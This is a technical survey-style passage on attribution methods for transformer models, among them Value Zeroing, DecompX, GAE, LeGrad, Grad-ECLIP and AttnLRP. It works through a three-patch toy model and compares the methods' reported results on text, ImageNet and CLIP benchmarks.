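GlobEnc and ALTI both leave out the MLP, which holds most of a layer's parameters. Mohebbi and colleagues include it by running the layer again. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets token j's value to zero in every head, keeps all the attention weights as they were, and recomputes the layer's output for token i. The score is the cosine distance between the new and old outputs:

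C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i without v_j, x̃_i)

Zeroing a token's value leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, so the score isolates the value's effect through that layer. Removing the whole token would also remove its key, and the softmax would then redistribute its attention weight among the other tokens. The score accounts for the residual connection, both normalisations and the MLP without approximating any of them. The method needs one extra run of the layer for each token, or 197 × 12 = 2,364 layer runs for one image in a base-size ViT, but it can reuse the attention weights.

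In the three-patch model, zeroing each value vector in turn gives distances of about 0.004, 0.17 and 0.33, so patch 3 again has the highest score. The distance also has no sign, and it can miss redundant evidence. If two patches contribute the same vector and no other patch contributes anything, removing either one shortens the output without changing its direction. Both patches then score zero, even though together they produce the whole output.

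Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences where one cue word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT solved 96% of these cases before any extra training, so it must get the information from the cue. Raw attention weights pointed to the cue word less often than random scores did. Norms did much better, and Value Zeroing did best.

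This is partly a test of plausibility, because a person expects the model to use the cue. A test of faithfulness measured how far the probability of the correct form fell when each word was blanked out. In a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, the rank correlation with these drops was −0.07 for attention weights, 0.14 for norms, −0.09 for GlobEnc, 0.19 for ALTI and 0.31 for Value Zeroing. Even the highest of these correlations is weak.

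Part of the weakness may come from rollout, which Mohebbi and colleagues used to combine the layers. Value Zeroing describes one layer at a time, and *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses it this way to trace how different cue words influence a target word from layer to layer.

### Carrying whole vectors to the classifier

Rollout needs a single number for each pair of tokens in each layer. If token 5 sends a long vector to token 8, the number records the length but not the direction, and the next layer may ignore that direction completely. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the vectors. They write every token's vector in every layer as a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

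x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

The parts then go through the model separately, as follows:

1. Attention averages the parts that come from the same input token, using the model's own attention weights and the value and output projections.
2. The residual connection adds the old parts to the new ones.
3. Layer normalisation acts on each part through the function g above.
4. In the MLP, the activation φ turns a total input z into φ(z). DecompX multiplies every part of z by the same slope, φ(z)/z, so the parts still add up to φ(z).
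5. Each bias vector goes to the parts in proportion to the absolute size of their dot products with it.

DecompX applies the same method to the classifier, which gives a signed score for each input token and each class. These scores satisfy conservation. For the three-patch model, DecompX recovers each patch's contribution to the class score exactly, so patch 3 now gets a negative score.

The slope rule is a choice, and other rules would also preserve the total. For example, some activations pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If two tokens supply 2 and −3 to such an activation, the total is −1 and the output and slope are both 0, so both tokens get a score of 0. Without the −3, however, the output would have been 2. DecompX also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out the query-key path. Its scores still add up to the class score, so checking for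 conservation doesn't reveal this omission.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in four text tasks and averaged BERT's accuracy over different amounts of masking. A lower average indicates a better ranking.

| Method | Film reviews | Sentence entailment (MNLI) | Question answering (QNLI) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.1 | 48.1 | 64.9 | 47.7 |
| ALTI | 57.7 | 45.9 | 63.9 | 43.3 |
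| Integrated gradients | 64.5 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 45.2 |
| DecompX | 40.8 | 32.6 | 57.5 | 38.7 |

In the reverse test on film reviews, keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered accuracy by 2.64 points from 92.89%. Accuracy fell by 7.34 points with the next-best vector-splitting method and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

They also removed the components of DecompX one at a time. Leaving out the classifier did the most damage, more than leaving out the MLP, while leaving out the biases made little difference to the ranking. Even without the MLP and the biases, passing on whole vectors beat GlobEnc. This suggests that reducing vectors to numbers in every layer does more harm than treating the MLP imperfectly. All these tests used English text and models the size of BERT, because they lacked the resources to evaluate larger ones.

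### The same methods on images

GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX succeeded on text, but that success did not carry over directly to images. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested them on three vision transformers, two trained on ImageNet photographs and one on bone X-rays. As first formulated, the methods did worse than an existing gradient-weighted form of rollout. On a base-size ViT with 8-pixel patches, ALTI produced maps that were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication across layers, because the product of many small numbers approaches zero, and ALTI sets some of them to zero to begin with. GlobEnc had the same problem on a larger model.

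DecompX doesn't multiply scores in this way, but its maps were noisy when it started from the first layer and improved when it started later. Mehri and colleagues therefore run a method from several starting layers and add up the maps:

M = Σ_l A(f_l, x_l),  for l from ⌈L/2⌉ to L − 1

Here L is the number of layers, which are numbered from zero, f_l is the part of the model from layer l to the end, x_l is the input to that part, and A is any method that scores tokens. Starting the sum at layer 0 gives PLUS, and starting halfway gives SkipPLUS, which adds up six maps for a 12-layer model.

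DecompX with SkipPLUS did best on nearly every measure, including overlap with object outlines and tests that delete patches. The exception was a test that inserts patches in ranked order, where it was only close to the best on the larger ImageNet model. Random orderings also did well on insertion tests, because these models can recognise many images from a random selection of patches.

SkipPLUS draws each token's score over its original patch, even though tokens halfway through the model have already exchanged information for six layers. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout because of this mixing. The good results of SkipPLUS suggest that the tokens still mostly represent their own patches at that depth, but the method assumes this without tracing how information moved between tokens.

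Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, designed a method for vision transformers from the start. TokenTM compares each token's vector E_j on entering a layer with the vector Ẽ_j that the value and output projections make of it, and gives the token a weight

w_j = (‖Ẽ_j‖ / ‖E_j‖) × exp(cos(E_j, Ẽ_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(E_k, Ẽ_k))

The first factor is the change in the token's length, and the second is larger for tokens that keep their direction. TokenTM multiplies column j of the attention matrix by w_j, adds the identity matrix for the residual connection, and treats the MLP as a layer in which each token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the matrices across layers, starting from the lengths of the input tokens.

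The direction factor is hard to justify as a measure of importance. It gives more weight to a token whose vector changes direction less, whereas ALTI compares a contribution with the output it helps to form. A projection that turns a patch's vector towards the features the classifier needs would lower the patch's weight. The factors also add up to one over all tokens, so they average 1/197 in a base-size ViT. Unless the length ratios are large, each layer's matrix stays close to the identity, so the product over the layers is nearly a sum. This may partly explain TokenTM's success, since Mehri and colleagues also found that adding maps works better than multiplying them.

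On ImageNet photographs with object outlines, TokenTM classified 81.8% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 59.1% for raw attention and 59.0% for rollout. In a perturbation test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, TokenTM scored 15.75 (lower is better), compared with 25.44 for raw attention and 32.34 for rollout.

These comparisons overstate the contribution of the values, because TokenTM also multiplies the attention weights by the positive part of the gradient of the class probability with respect to those weights. Gradient-weighted rollout, which does this without the values, reached 79.1% and 15.88. When Wu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on a base-size ViT, combining the layers raised pixel accuracy from 52.9% to 76.3%. The length factor then raised it to 77.5%, and the direction factor to 78.2%. Most of TokenTM's advantage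 over attention maps therefore comes from the class gradients and the way it combines layers, and only a small part comes from the size and direction of the transformed vectors.

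## Combining class gradients with the values

The gradient that TokenTM multiplies into the attention weights looks like a fact about attention alone, but it already contains the values.

Take a head's output for the class token, o = Σ_j a_j v_j, and raise one weight a_j by a small amount ε while the other weights stay the same. The output moves by ε v_j. The class score y then changes by ε times the dot product of v_j with the gradient of y at the head's output, so

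dy/da_j = (dy/do) · v_j

The vector dy/do accounts for everything after the head: the output projection, the residual connection, the MLP, any later layers and the classifier. The identity is the chain rule, so it is exact even when those steps are nonlinear.

In the three-patch model, dy/do is g = (1, −0.5), and the gradients for the three patches are 0.1, 1 and −2. Multiplying them by the attention weights recovers the patches' contributions to the class score, 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20, so patch 2 raises the score most and patch 3 lowers it. In a real model, the steps after the head are nonlinear, and the products add up to o·dy/do, which generally differs from y.

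The product a_j · dy/da_j is also the value term of gradient-times-input. If several tokens i attend to token j, the value term v_j · dy/dv_j equals Σ_i A_ij · dy/dA_ij, the sum of column j in the elementwise product of the weights and their gradients. This term leaves out the layer's own query-key path, since the derivative treats each weight as an independent variable. But it includes the query-key paths of later layers, because the gradient passes back through their softmaxes.

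### Generic Attention Explainability

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, put this product into rollout. Their method usually goes by the name GAE. For each layer it computes

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A ⊙ dy/dA)

The method starts with R equal to the identity matrix, replaces R with R + ĀR at each layer from first to last, and takes the map from the class token's row. With a single layer, the three patches score 0.06, 0.30 and 0.

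On the ImageNet perturbation test also used for rollout, GAE scored 17.32 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first and 54.61 when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first, both better than rollout's 20.05 and 53.10. Taking the gradient of the true class instead of the predicted one improved the scores to 16.72 and 55.67, so the maps respond to the choice of class. An older method from the same group replaces the attention weights in the product with scores from relevance propagation, which needs custom code for every type of layer. It did about as well (17.03 and 54.16), and Chefer and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation is unnecessary.

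GAE also works where queries come from one input and the keys and values from another. LXMERT, which answers questions about images, has such layers between text and image. On 10,000 questions, removing the top-ranked image tokens first gave scores of 51.1 for GAE, 54.17 for raw attention and 57.23 for rollout. In the object detector DETR, masks cut from GAE's maps reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the next-best method. These masks are still crude. Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum overlap for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 because the other methods were barely above chance at stricter settings.

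Using rollout here is odd because the gradient at an early layer already accounts for everything that later layers do with the information, and rollout multiplies by those later layers again. One result is that the map depends on the scale of the class score. Multiplying the score by ten makes every gradient ten times larger, so paths with one attention step grow tenfold and paths with two steps grow a hundredfold, although the patches' relative contributions haven't changed.

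The damage may be small in practice. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the accumulated entries small. Products of these entries are even smaller, so the class token's row of R is then close to the sum of its rows from all the layers.

### LeGrad: the gradient alone

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, add up the layers outright and drop the attention weights from the product. The method has four steps:

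1. Average the output tokens of layer l and apply the model's classifier to the average. This gives the layer its own score, s_l.
2. Differentiate s_l with respect to the layer's attention matrix and set negative entries to zero.
3. Average over the heads and over the receiving tokens, which leaves one number per patch.
4. Average over the layers and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

In the three-patch model, LeGrad's map for a single layer has entries of 0.1, 1 and 0 before rescaling. By the identity, each entry is the dot product of a value and a gradient, so the layer's queries and keys affect the map only by changing the point at which LeGrad takes the gradient. A patch that gets almost no attention from the class token can therefore have the largest entry. LeGrad shows where more attention would raise the class score, which may differ from where attention did raise it.

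The scores s_l also differ from the class score. The classifier was trained on the last layer's features, but LeGrad also applies it to features from earlier layers. Even in the last layer, LeGrad uses the average of the tokens, whereas most vision transformers use the class token.

The case for dropping the attention weights is that vision transformers often give very large weights to a few background tokens. According to the published supplement to *LeGrad*, the gradients for such tokens are close to zero. By the identity, their values must then be short or nearly perpendicular to the direction that matters for the class. Kobayashi and colleagues found something similar for BERT's separator tokens. Multiplying the weight by the gradient should also suppress the background tokens, unless the weight is so large that the product still stands out.

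The table compares the methods, using the true class as the target. The first two rows are for a base-size ViT trained on ImageNet. The last two show the overlap with annotated objects for OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

| Test | Raw attention | GAE | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked pixels removed first (lower is better) | 24.01 | 16.75 | 14.13 |
| Bottom-ranked pixels removed first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 55.70 | 56.43 |
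| Overlap, ImageNet-Segmentation | 43.83 | 47.47 | 58.66 |
| Overlap, OpenImages V7 | 0.94 | 5.87 | 48.38 |

The large gap on OpenImages is probably due more to the test than to the methods. Bousselham and colleagues cut the maps at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a map with one very bright patch loses nearly everything else, even if it ranks the patches well. When they tested the same OpenCLIP model by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs, LeGrad scored 13.97 and GAE 17.70, a much smaller difference. TextSpan, which compares intermediate features with the text, scored 14.26 on that test but only 9.44 on OpenImages.

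### Gradient times token

A third option is to multiply the gradient by the token itself. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) does this for the normalised tokens that enter the last attention layer. Each patch gets the score x·dy/dx, with the sign kept.

This gradient-times-input score splits into query, key and value terms. The query term is zero for every patch, because in the last layer only the class token's query can affect the class score. That leaves the key term and the value term, which is the attention weight times its gradient.

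Brocki and colleagues noticed that patches with zero attention always scored zero. They inferred that everything not proportional to the attention weight must vanish, which would leave only the value term, but they had no theoretical argument for why the key term should vanish. The key term doesn't have to vanish, because the derivative of the softmax also contains the attention weight as a factor, so both terms are zero for a patch with zero attention. In the three-patch model, the key terms are about −0.06, 0.28 and 0, and the full scores are about −0.005, 0.58 and −0.20. Including the key term changes patch 1's score from weak support to almost zero. It also makes the map depend on an offset that has no effect on the model.

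Brocki and colleagues tested their method on a small ViT pretrained with DINO, plus a linear classifier that reached 77.0% on ImageNet. They chose 1,000 images that contain more than one kind of object. They blurred pixels in the order each map ranked them, once from the most important and once from the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. The basic version of their method scored 632, GAE scored 643 and plain attention scored 393. Averaging the map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the tokens raised their method's score to 827.

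They then made each map for the wrong object in the image and measured how far the result fell. A large fall means the map depends strongly on the class. The fall was 739 for the basic version, 293 for GAE and 0 for attention. So GAE was about as faithful as the signed map for the right class but much worse at telling two classes apart. On 1,000 random ImageNet images, where rival objects are less common, GAE beat every other method on the blurring test.

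Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, use a similar product for text models. In each layer they multiply a token's output vector h by its gradient, multiply the result by the token's attention weight averaged over the heads, and add up the layers:

score_i = Σ_l (mean over heads of α_i^l) × (h_i^l · dy/dh_i^l)

The scores keep their sign, so a word can count against a class. Qiang and colleagues tested the scores with BERT and two of its variants on sentiment, inference, paraphrase and question-answering data, and found them more faithful than those from attention, rollout and relevance propagation. They also found that adding up the scores across layers worked better than rollout.

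The formula contains no value vector, however, so the attention-gradient identity doesn't apply to it. The weight and the vector also come from different steps, since the weight α in layer l describes how much of the token's previous vector went to the other tokens, while the gradient describes how later layers use its new vector. If the classifier uses only the class token, the last layer adds nothing to any word's score, because the words' final vectors don't affect the output.

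### What discarding negative gradients loses

GAE and LeGrad set negative gradients to zero, so their maps don't distinguish evidence against the class from irrelevant parts of the image. In the three-patch model, patch 3 lowers the score by 0.2 but gets a 0, the same as an empty corner of the image.

Both methods discard negative values before averaging over heads, so they can also make a patch that lowers the class score appear to raise it. Suppose a patch adds 0.4 to the class score through one head and subtracts 0.6 through another. Its net effect is −0.2, but GAE averages 0.4 and 0 and gives it a score of 0.2.

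Still, discarding negatives can improve test results. The supplement to *LeGrad* reports an experiment that multiplied a large OpenCLIP model's negative gradients by a factor from 0 (discarded) to 1 (kept in full). The maps got worse as the factor increased. The score rose steadily from 15.23 to 16.80 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, and fell from 54.48 to 52.01 when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first. This may be specific to LeGrad, whose formula has no attention weights, so a strongly negative gradient counts in full even if the patch receives almost no attention.

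Cui and colleagues made a more direct comparison within GAE. They kept the weights, the averaging and the rollout, and changed only the treatment of the gradient:

- The positive version is ordinary GAE.
- The complete version keeps the sign of every gradient.
- The absolute version uses the size of every gradient and ignores its sign.

For a single layer of the three-patch model, these give (0.06, 0.30, 0), (0.06, 0.30, −0.20) and (0.06, 0.30, 0.20).

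In a base-size ViT, the absolute version highlighted objects and not the background, but it couldn't distinguish between classes. The complete version did best on images with two kinds of object. It gave the target positive scores and the other object negative ones, with less background noise, whereas GAE often gave the other object some positive relevance. On images with one object, the complete version didn't cover the object properly.

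Cui and colleagues explain this failure by saying that the other 999 classes jointly pull attention in a direction that is hard to interpret. That can't be literally true of the gradient they use, because the derivative of one class score before the softmax involves only that class's row of the classifier. Other classes can matter only through what the model learned in training. Rollout may be part of the problem, because it multiplies entries from different layers. Two negative entries then make a positive one, even though each already measured an effect on the final score.

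To address the problem of single-object images, they joined a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet images and ran perturbation tests on a base-size and a large ViT. The complete and positive versions did about equally well when they removed the highest-ranked tokens first. The complete version was clearly better when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, because it ranked the zebra lowest and removing the zebra improved recognition of the original object. Every image in this test contains a competing object, so it is about as favourable to signed maps as a test can be.

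Signs are most useful for asking why a model preferred one class to another. Cui and colleagues examined a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird) that the model classified as a bald eagle. They differentiated the gap between the two class scores, divided by the first, instead of a single score. The map assigned the bird's white head, the most recognisable feature of a bald eagle, to "kite". They then looked through the training data and found many bald eagles in the kite category. The other methods they tried on this photograph had not uncovered the problem.

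The sign is also hard to interpret because its zero point is partly arbitrary. Suppose we add the vector (2, 0) to every value in the three-patch model and the classifier subtracts it again. The attention weights add up to one, so the head's output also shifts by (2, 0), and the class score is still 0.16. But the attention gradients are now 2.1, 3 and 0, and their products with the weights are 1.26, 0.90 and 0. Patch 1 now has the largest product, and none of the products is negative to show evidence against the class, even though the model makes exactly the same predictions.

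In real models, a bias in the value projection can add the same vector to every value, which shifts the gradients for all of a query's attention weights by the same amount. The shift matters because each of these gradients treats the other weights as fixed, whereas a softmax can't raise one weight without lowering others. Subtracting the attention-weighted average of the query's gradients from each one removes the shift, and differentiating through the softmax includes this subtraction.

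### Grad-ECLIP

The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) reports that attention-based maps work poorly on CLIP because its attention is extremely sparse. The paper's method uses the values as features, weights their channels (the entries of the value vectors) with a gradient, and replaces the attention weights with a softer comparison of queries and keys.

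The derivation starts by treating the image vector as a sum of contributions from the attention layers, which assumes that the steps after each layer are roughly linear. It then approximates the matching score S by a weighted sum of the entries of o, the class token's attention output, and chooses the weights that match the gradient of S. For an image, the method runs as follows:

1. Run the image encoder with the last attention layer changed from several heads to a single head that covers all channels.
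2. Compute the channel weights w = dS/do.
3. Compute q·k_i for the class token's query and every patch key, and rescale the results so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. These are the "loosened" weights λ_i.
4. Give patch i the score max(0, λ_i (w·v_i)) and display the scores over the image as usual.

The method handles the text encoder the same way, holding the image fixed, but adds up the maps of the last eight layers. For images, using more layers made the maps less faithful.

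In the three-patch model, with the class score in place of S, w·v_i is 0.1, 1 and −2. The products q·k_i are ln 6, ln 3 and 0, so the loosened weights are 1, 0.61 and 0. The final scores are 0.1, 0.61 and 0, so patch 2 has the highest. Patch 3 would score 0 even if it strongly supported the class, because the rescaling always gives the patch with the lowest similarity a weight of zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CLIP with a base-size ViT and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed pixels (deletion) or added them (insertion) in ranked order, in 100 steps of 0.5% each, and averaged CLIP's accuracy over the steps. The table gives results for maps of the true class. MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare patch features directly with the text, without using gradients.

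| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| GAE | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP, no loosened weights | 0.254 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |

Grad-ECLIP clearly leads on deletion, but its difference from CLIPSurgery on insertion is not statistically significant. In a second test, CLIP matched photographs from the COCO dataset with their captions. Grad-ECLIP was best on both deletion and insertion when CLIP searched for the image, but when CLIP searched for the caption, MaskCLIP was slightly ahead on deletion and GAE on insertion.

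The loosened weights contribute little on ImageNet, where setting them all to 1 worsens deletion by 0.008 and insertion by 0.012. They matter more on COCO image search, where the same change worsens deletion from 0.125 to 0.139 and insertion from 0.158 to 0.140. Putting the softmax weights back gave maps that looked the same as raw attention.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without the maps and 80.0% with them. The round without maps always came first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided.

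### Does Grad-ECLIP explain CLIP?

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, object that the method is less new than it seems and that it explains a different model. They have a stake in this, because they develop a rival approach based on attention gradients. They wrote the critique after reviewers kept asking them to compare their work with Grad-ECLIP.

The first objection follows from the identity at the start of this section. The channel weights w are the gradient at the head's output, so w·v_i is dS/da_i. Cui and Fan define Attention-ECLIP as this attention gradient times the same loosened weight. They ran it and Grad-ECLIP on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.006 at any step, which they attribute to numerical details and randomness. Without the loosened weights, Grad-ECLIP is therefore close to LeGrad restricted to the last layer and the class token's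 row. This shows which family of methods Grad-ECLIP belongs to, but it doesn't show that its maps are poor.

The second, more serious objection is that Grad-ECLIP replaces the heads in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder with a single head while keeping the trained parameters. CLIP's image encoder has 12 heads per layer, each with its own softmax. Cui and Fan measured how this replacement affects CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same classes as ImageNet.

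| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.90% | 83.39% |
| Single head in the last image layer | 2.22% | 5.23% |
| Single head in the last text layer | 51.93% | 80.50% |
| Single head in the last eight text layers | 31.29% | 57.38% |

Grad-ECLIP differentiates an altered version of CLIP's image encoder that can hardly recognise anything. Zhao and colleagues disclose the change, a single softmax over all channels, and argue that it picks out the most important information. But a saliency map for the altered model's score does not necessarily apply to CLIP's score.

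Merging the heads may also create some of the sparsity that the loosened weights are meant to reduce, because it makes attention far more concentrated wherever the heads agree. A dot product over all 768 channels is the sum of the 12 heads' dot products, and the formula divides it by √768 instead of √64. Suppose one patch's scaled score is 2 higher than another's in every head. Each head then gives the first patch about 7 times as much weight as the second. In the merged head, the difference in scores is 24/√12, or about 6.9, so the first patch gets about 1,000 times as much weight.

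Cui and Fan find it suspicious that such a poor model yields such good-looking maps, and propose the principle that explanations should match a model's performance. Their account of why this happens is more convincing than the principle. An attention gradient shows where attention should go to raise the score, whether or not it went there. The product of weight and gradient also depends on where attention did go, and the loosened weights blur that part. To illustrate this, they froze everything in the altered model except the last layer's attention map and adjusted the map to raise the matching score. The product of weight and gradient changed along with the model's performance, while the loosened weights stayed the same.

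The loosened weights can reverse the order in which ordinary attention ranks the keys. The algorithm, as Cui and Fan describe it, first scales the query and keys to length one, a step that the published formula omits. With a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the original dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so ordinary attention gives the second key more weight. After scaling, the dot products are 0.8 and 0.71, and the loosened weights are 1 and 0.

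Their measurements also cast doubt on whether the loosened weights help with images. On the 1,000 ImageNet images, in steps of 10%, Grad-ECLIP did better without the weights at every step of both tests. After half the pixels were deleted, accuracy fell to 0.183 without the weights but only to 0.216 with them. On text, the weights did help. The sample was smaller and the steps were coarser than in the original ablation, which might explain the disagreement, but the evidence for including the weights is not strong when they help in some set-ups and hurt in others.

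Grad-ECLIP may still rank the patches well. The deletion tests must have run on the original CLIP, since accuracy on Cui and Fan's sample starts at 0.71. In the larger study, Grad-ECLIP's maps predicted the original CLIP's behaviour better than the alternatives did. This is probably because the two models have identical values in the last layer, since the number of heads affects only how attention mixes them. The gradient w does change, but it may not change much if the steps after the layer are close to linear.

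The single head is also unnecessary for the first stage. In the original model, o consists of the 12 heads' outputs laid end to end, and the same chain rule gives

w·v_i = Σ_h dS/da_(h,i)

where a_(h,i) is head h's weight on patch i. Multiplying each term by a_(h,i) before adding them up would bring in CLIP's real attention weights as well. Zhao and colleagues did try their method with the original heads on an example photograph of a dog and a car, and the map highlighted some of the surroundings along with the object. They took this as a reason to prefer the single head, but the surroundings may be part of what CLIP uses.

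## Tracing a prediction back through queries and keys

GAE, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP compute attention gradients as if each attention weight could change alone, which the softmax doesn't allow. Queries and keys can only move attention from some tokens to others, so tracing a prediction back to them requires going through the softmax first.

### The softmax derivative

Let s_j = q·k_j / √d be patch j's attention score, the number that enters the softmax. If s_j rises by a small amount ε, a_j rises by ε a_j (1 − a_j) and every other weight a_i falls by ε a_i a_j. By the attention-gradient identity, the class score changes at the rate g·v_i for each weight a_i, so

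dy/ds_j = a_j (1 − a_j) g·v_j − Σ_(i≠j) a_i a_j g·v_i = a_j (g·v_j − y)

The last step uses y = Σ_i a_i g·v_i. In a deeper model, dy/do replaces g, and o·dy/do replaces y.

More attention to a patch therefore raises the class score only if the patch's value is better for the class than the head's current average. In the three-patch model, the derivatives for patches 1, 2 and 3 are −0.036, 0.252 and −0.216. More attention to patch 1 would lower the class score, even though patch 1 contributes 0.06 to it. Raising s_1 by ε adds 0.24ε to patch 1's weight and takes 0.18ε from patch 2's and 0.06ε from patch 3's. The class score gains 0.024ε from the added weight on patch 1 and 0.12ε from the reduced weight on patch 3, but loses 0.18ε from the reduced weight on patch 2.

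### Scores for the query, keys and values

Each attention score is a product of the query and a key, so the chain rule gives

k_j·dy/dk_j = s_j dy/ds_j  and  q·dy/dq = Σ_j s_j dy/ds_j

The query's total always equals the keys' total. With the value terms from the splitting identity, the three-patch model has these gradient-times-activation scores:

| Tensor | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
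|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.060 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0.160 |
| Keys | −0.065 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.212 |
| Query (class token) | – | – | – | 0.212 |

Together they come to about 0.58, but the class score is 0.16, so conservation fails. Ali and colleagues show that the error is twice the covariance, under the attention weights, between the attention scores and what the tokens contribute, which here is 2 × 0.212. The covariance is positive when a head's highest attention scores go to the tokens that support the class, so gradient-times-input overstates the contribution of such heads. It understates the contribution of heads whose highest scores go to the tokens that support the class least. In a transformer trained on handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

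Adding a constant to all the attention scores also changes the keys' scores, and can change their ranking, even though the softmax cancels the constant. Software usually subtracts the largest attention score before computing a softmax, to avoid overflow. Here, that means subtracting ln 6 from all three keys. The keys' scores then go from (−0.065, 0.277, 0) to (0, −0.175, 0.387), so patch 3 now ranks first and patch 2 last.

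An attention score of zero has no special meaning. If the neutral point is the largest attention score, patch 3's positive saliency score makes sense, because its low key keeps attention away from a patch that would hurt the class. If the neutral point is zero, patch 3's key has no effect. Multiplying a gradient by an attention score requires choosing one of these neutral points, and the choice is usually unstated.

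### Chefer's normalisation

Relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it backwards, giving each input of a layer a share in proportion to what it added to the layer's output. This works when fixed weights multiply the inputs. In attention, however, the model computes both the attention weights A and the values V that it multiplies together. Applying the rule once to A and once to V gives the full relevance to each, which doubles the total.

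Chefer, Gur and Wolf dealt with this in the first of their two 2021 methods by rescaling the two results. If R is the relevance that arrives, and R_A and R_V are the totals that the rule gives to the weights and the values, the weights keep

R × |R_A| / (|R_A| + |R_V|)

and the values keep the rest. In the three-patch model the two totals are equal, so each side gets 0.08. The method then multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients and continues as GAE does.

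Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this product approximates a squared relevance. In the three-patch model, patch j's relevance is half of a_j (g·v_j) and the gradient is g·v_j, so their product is half of a_j (g·v_j)². Squaring removes the sign, so the patches score 0.003, 0.15 and 0.20, and patch 3 ranks first even though it counts against the class. Chefer and colleagues avoid this error because their rule for linear layers follows only positive contributions, so patch 3 receives no relevance. As a result, their map can't show evidence against the class.

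### Sending relevance only through the values

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, which makes the head an ordinary linear layer and sends all the relevance to the values. They also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. In code, this takes a few calls that stop the gradient at the attention weights and the divisor, followed by gradient-times-input, so the method needs no more compute than a normal backward pass. For the three-patch model, it gives only the value terms, which add up to the class score. In real models, the sums still differ slightly from the class score, probably because of biases in the linear layers.

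Most of the gains come from the normalisation step. In one test, Ali and colleagues started with a blank sentence, put the words back in ranked order and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the other test, they removed the least relevant words first and measured the squared change in the output. The table shows both results for a model trained on film reviews (SST-2).

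| Held constant | Adding words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient-times-input) | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation divisor | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Holding the attention weights constant barely helps in the first test. When it was the only change, it lowered the score on a second set of film reviews (IMDB) from 0.920 to 0.911. It does help in the removal test once the normalisation is fixed. These results support ignoring queries and keys less strongly than the method's overall success suggests.

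Value-only propagation also misses a token that matters only through its key. Suppose the three-patch model gets a fourth patch with a value of (0, 0) and a key of ln 10. The patch takes half of the attention but adds nothing to the output, so the class score falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Its value-only relevance is still zero, while the softmax derivative gives it 0.5 × (0 − 0.08) = −0.04.

### AttnLRP

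Achtibat and colleagues also send relevance through the queries and keys. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rules for one attention layer:

1. At the product AV, half the relevance goes to the attention weights and half to the values, with the usual proportional shares within each half.
2. At the softmax, score s_j receives s_j (R(a_j) − a_j Σ_i R(a_i)), where R(a_j) is the relevance of weight a_j.
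3. At the product of query and key, half goes to each.

Substituting these rules into one another shows that, within a single head, AttnLRP gives the same scores as gradient-times-activation, except that the value term is divided by two and the key and query terms are divided by four.

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Class token's query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-activation | −0.005 | 0.577 | −0.200 | 0.212 | 0.585 |
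| Value-only | 0.060 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.160 |
| AttnLRP | 0.014 | 0.219 | −0.100 | 0.053 | 0.186 |

AttnLRP's total is much closer to the class score of 0.16 but doesn't match it, because the softmax rule receives 0.08 of relevance and passes on 0.106. Achtibat and colleagues defend the mismatch by noting that a softmax over N tokens returns 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a built-in constant. They assign the missing or surplus relevance to that constant. They found that earlier rules, which force the total to match, can become numerically unstable.

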